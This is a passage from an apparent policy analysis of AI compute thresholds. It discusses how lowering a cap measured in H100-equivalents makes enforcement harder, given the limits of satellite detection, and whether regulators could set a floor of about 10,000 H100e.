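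Enforcement also gets harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect its cost to rise as more parties become able to break the rules, and they think even secret chip factories could become feasible if thresholds were much lower. Soon after its second year, the ceiling in the example also falls below 10,000 H100e, roughly the size of the smallest facility that satellite surveys can find reliably.

A regulator could decide in advance to stop lowering the ceiling at some floor, perhaps 10,000 H100e. Smaller fleets would stay outside the rule, and inspectors would not have to search for facilities they are unlikely to find. But each company's permitted output would stay constant for only about two years and then triple every year, so the government would need other rules ready by then.
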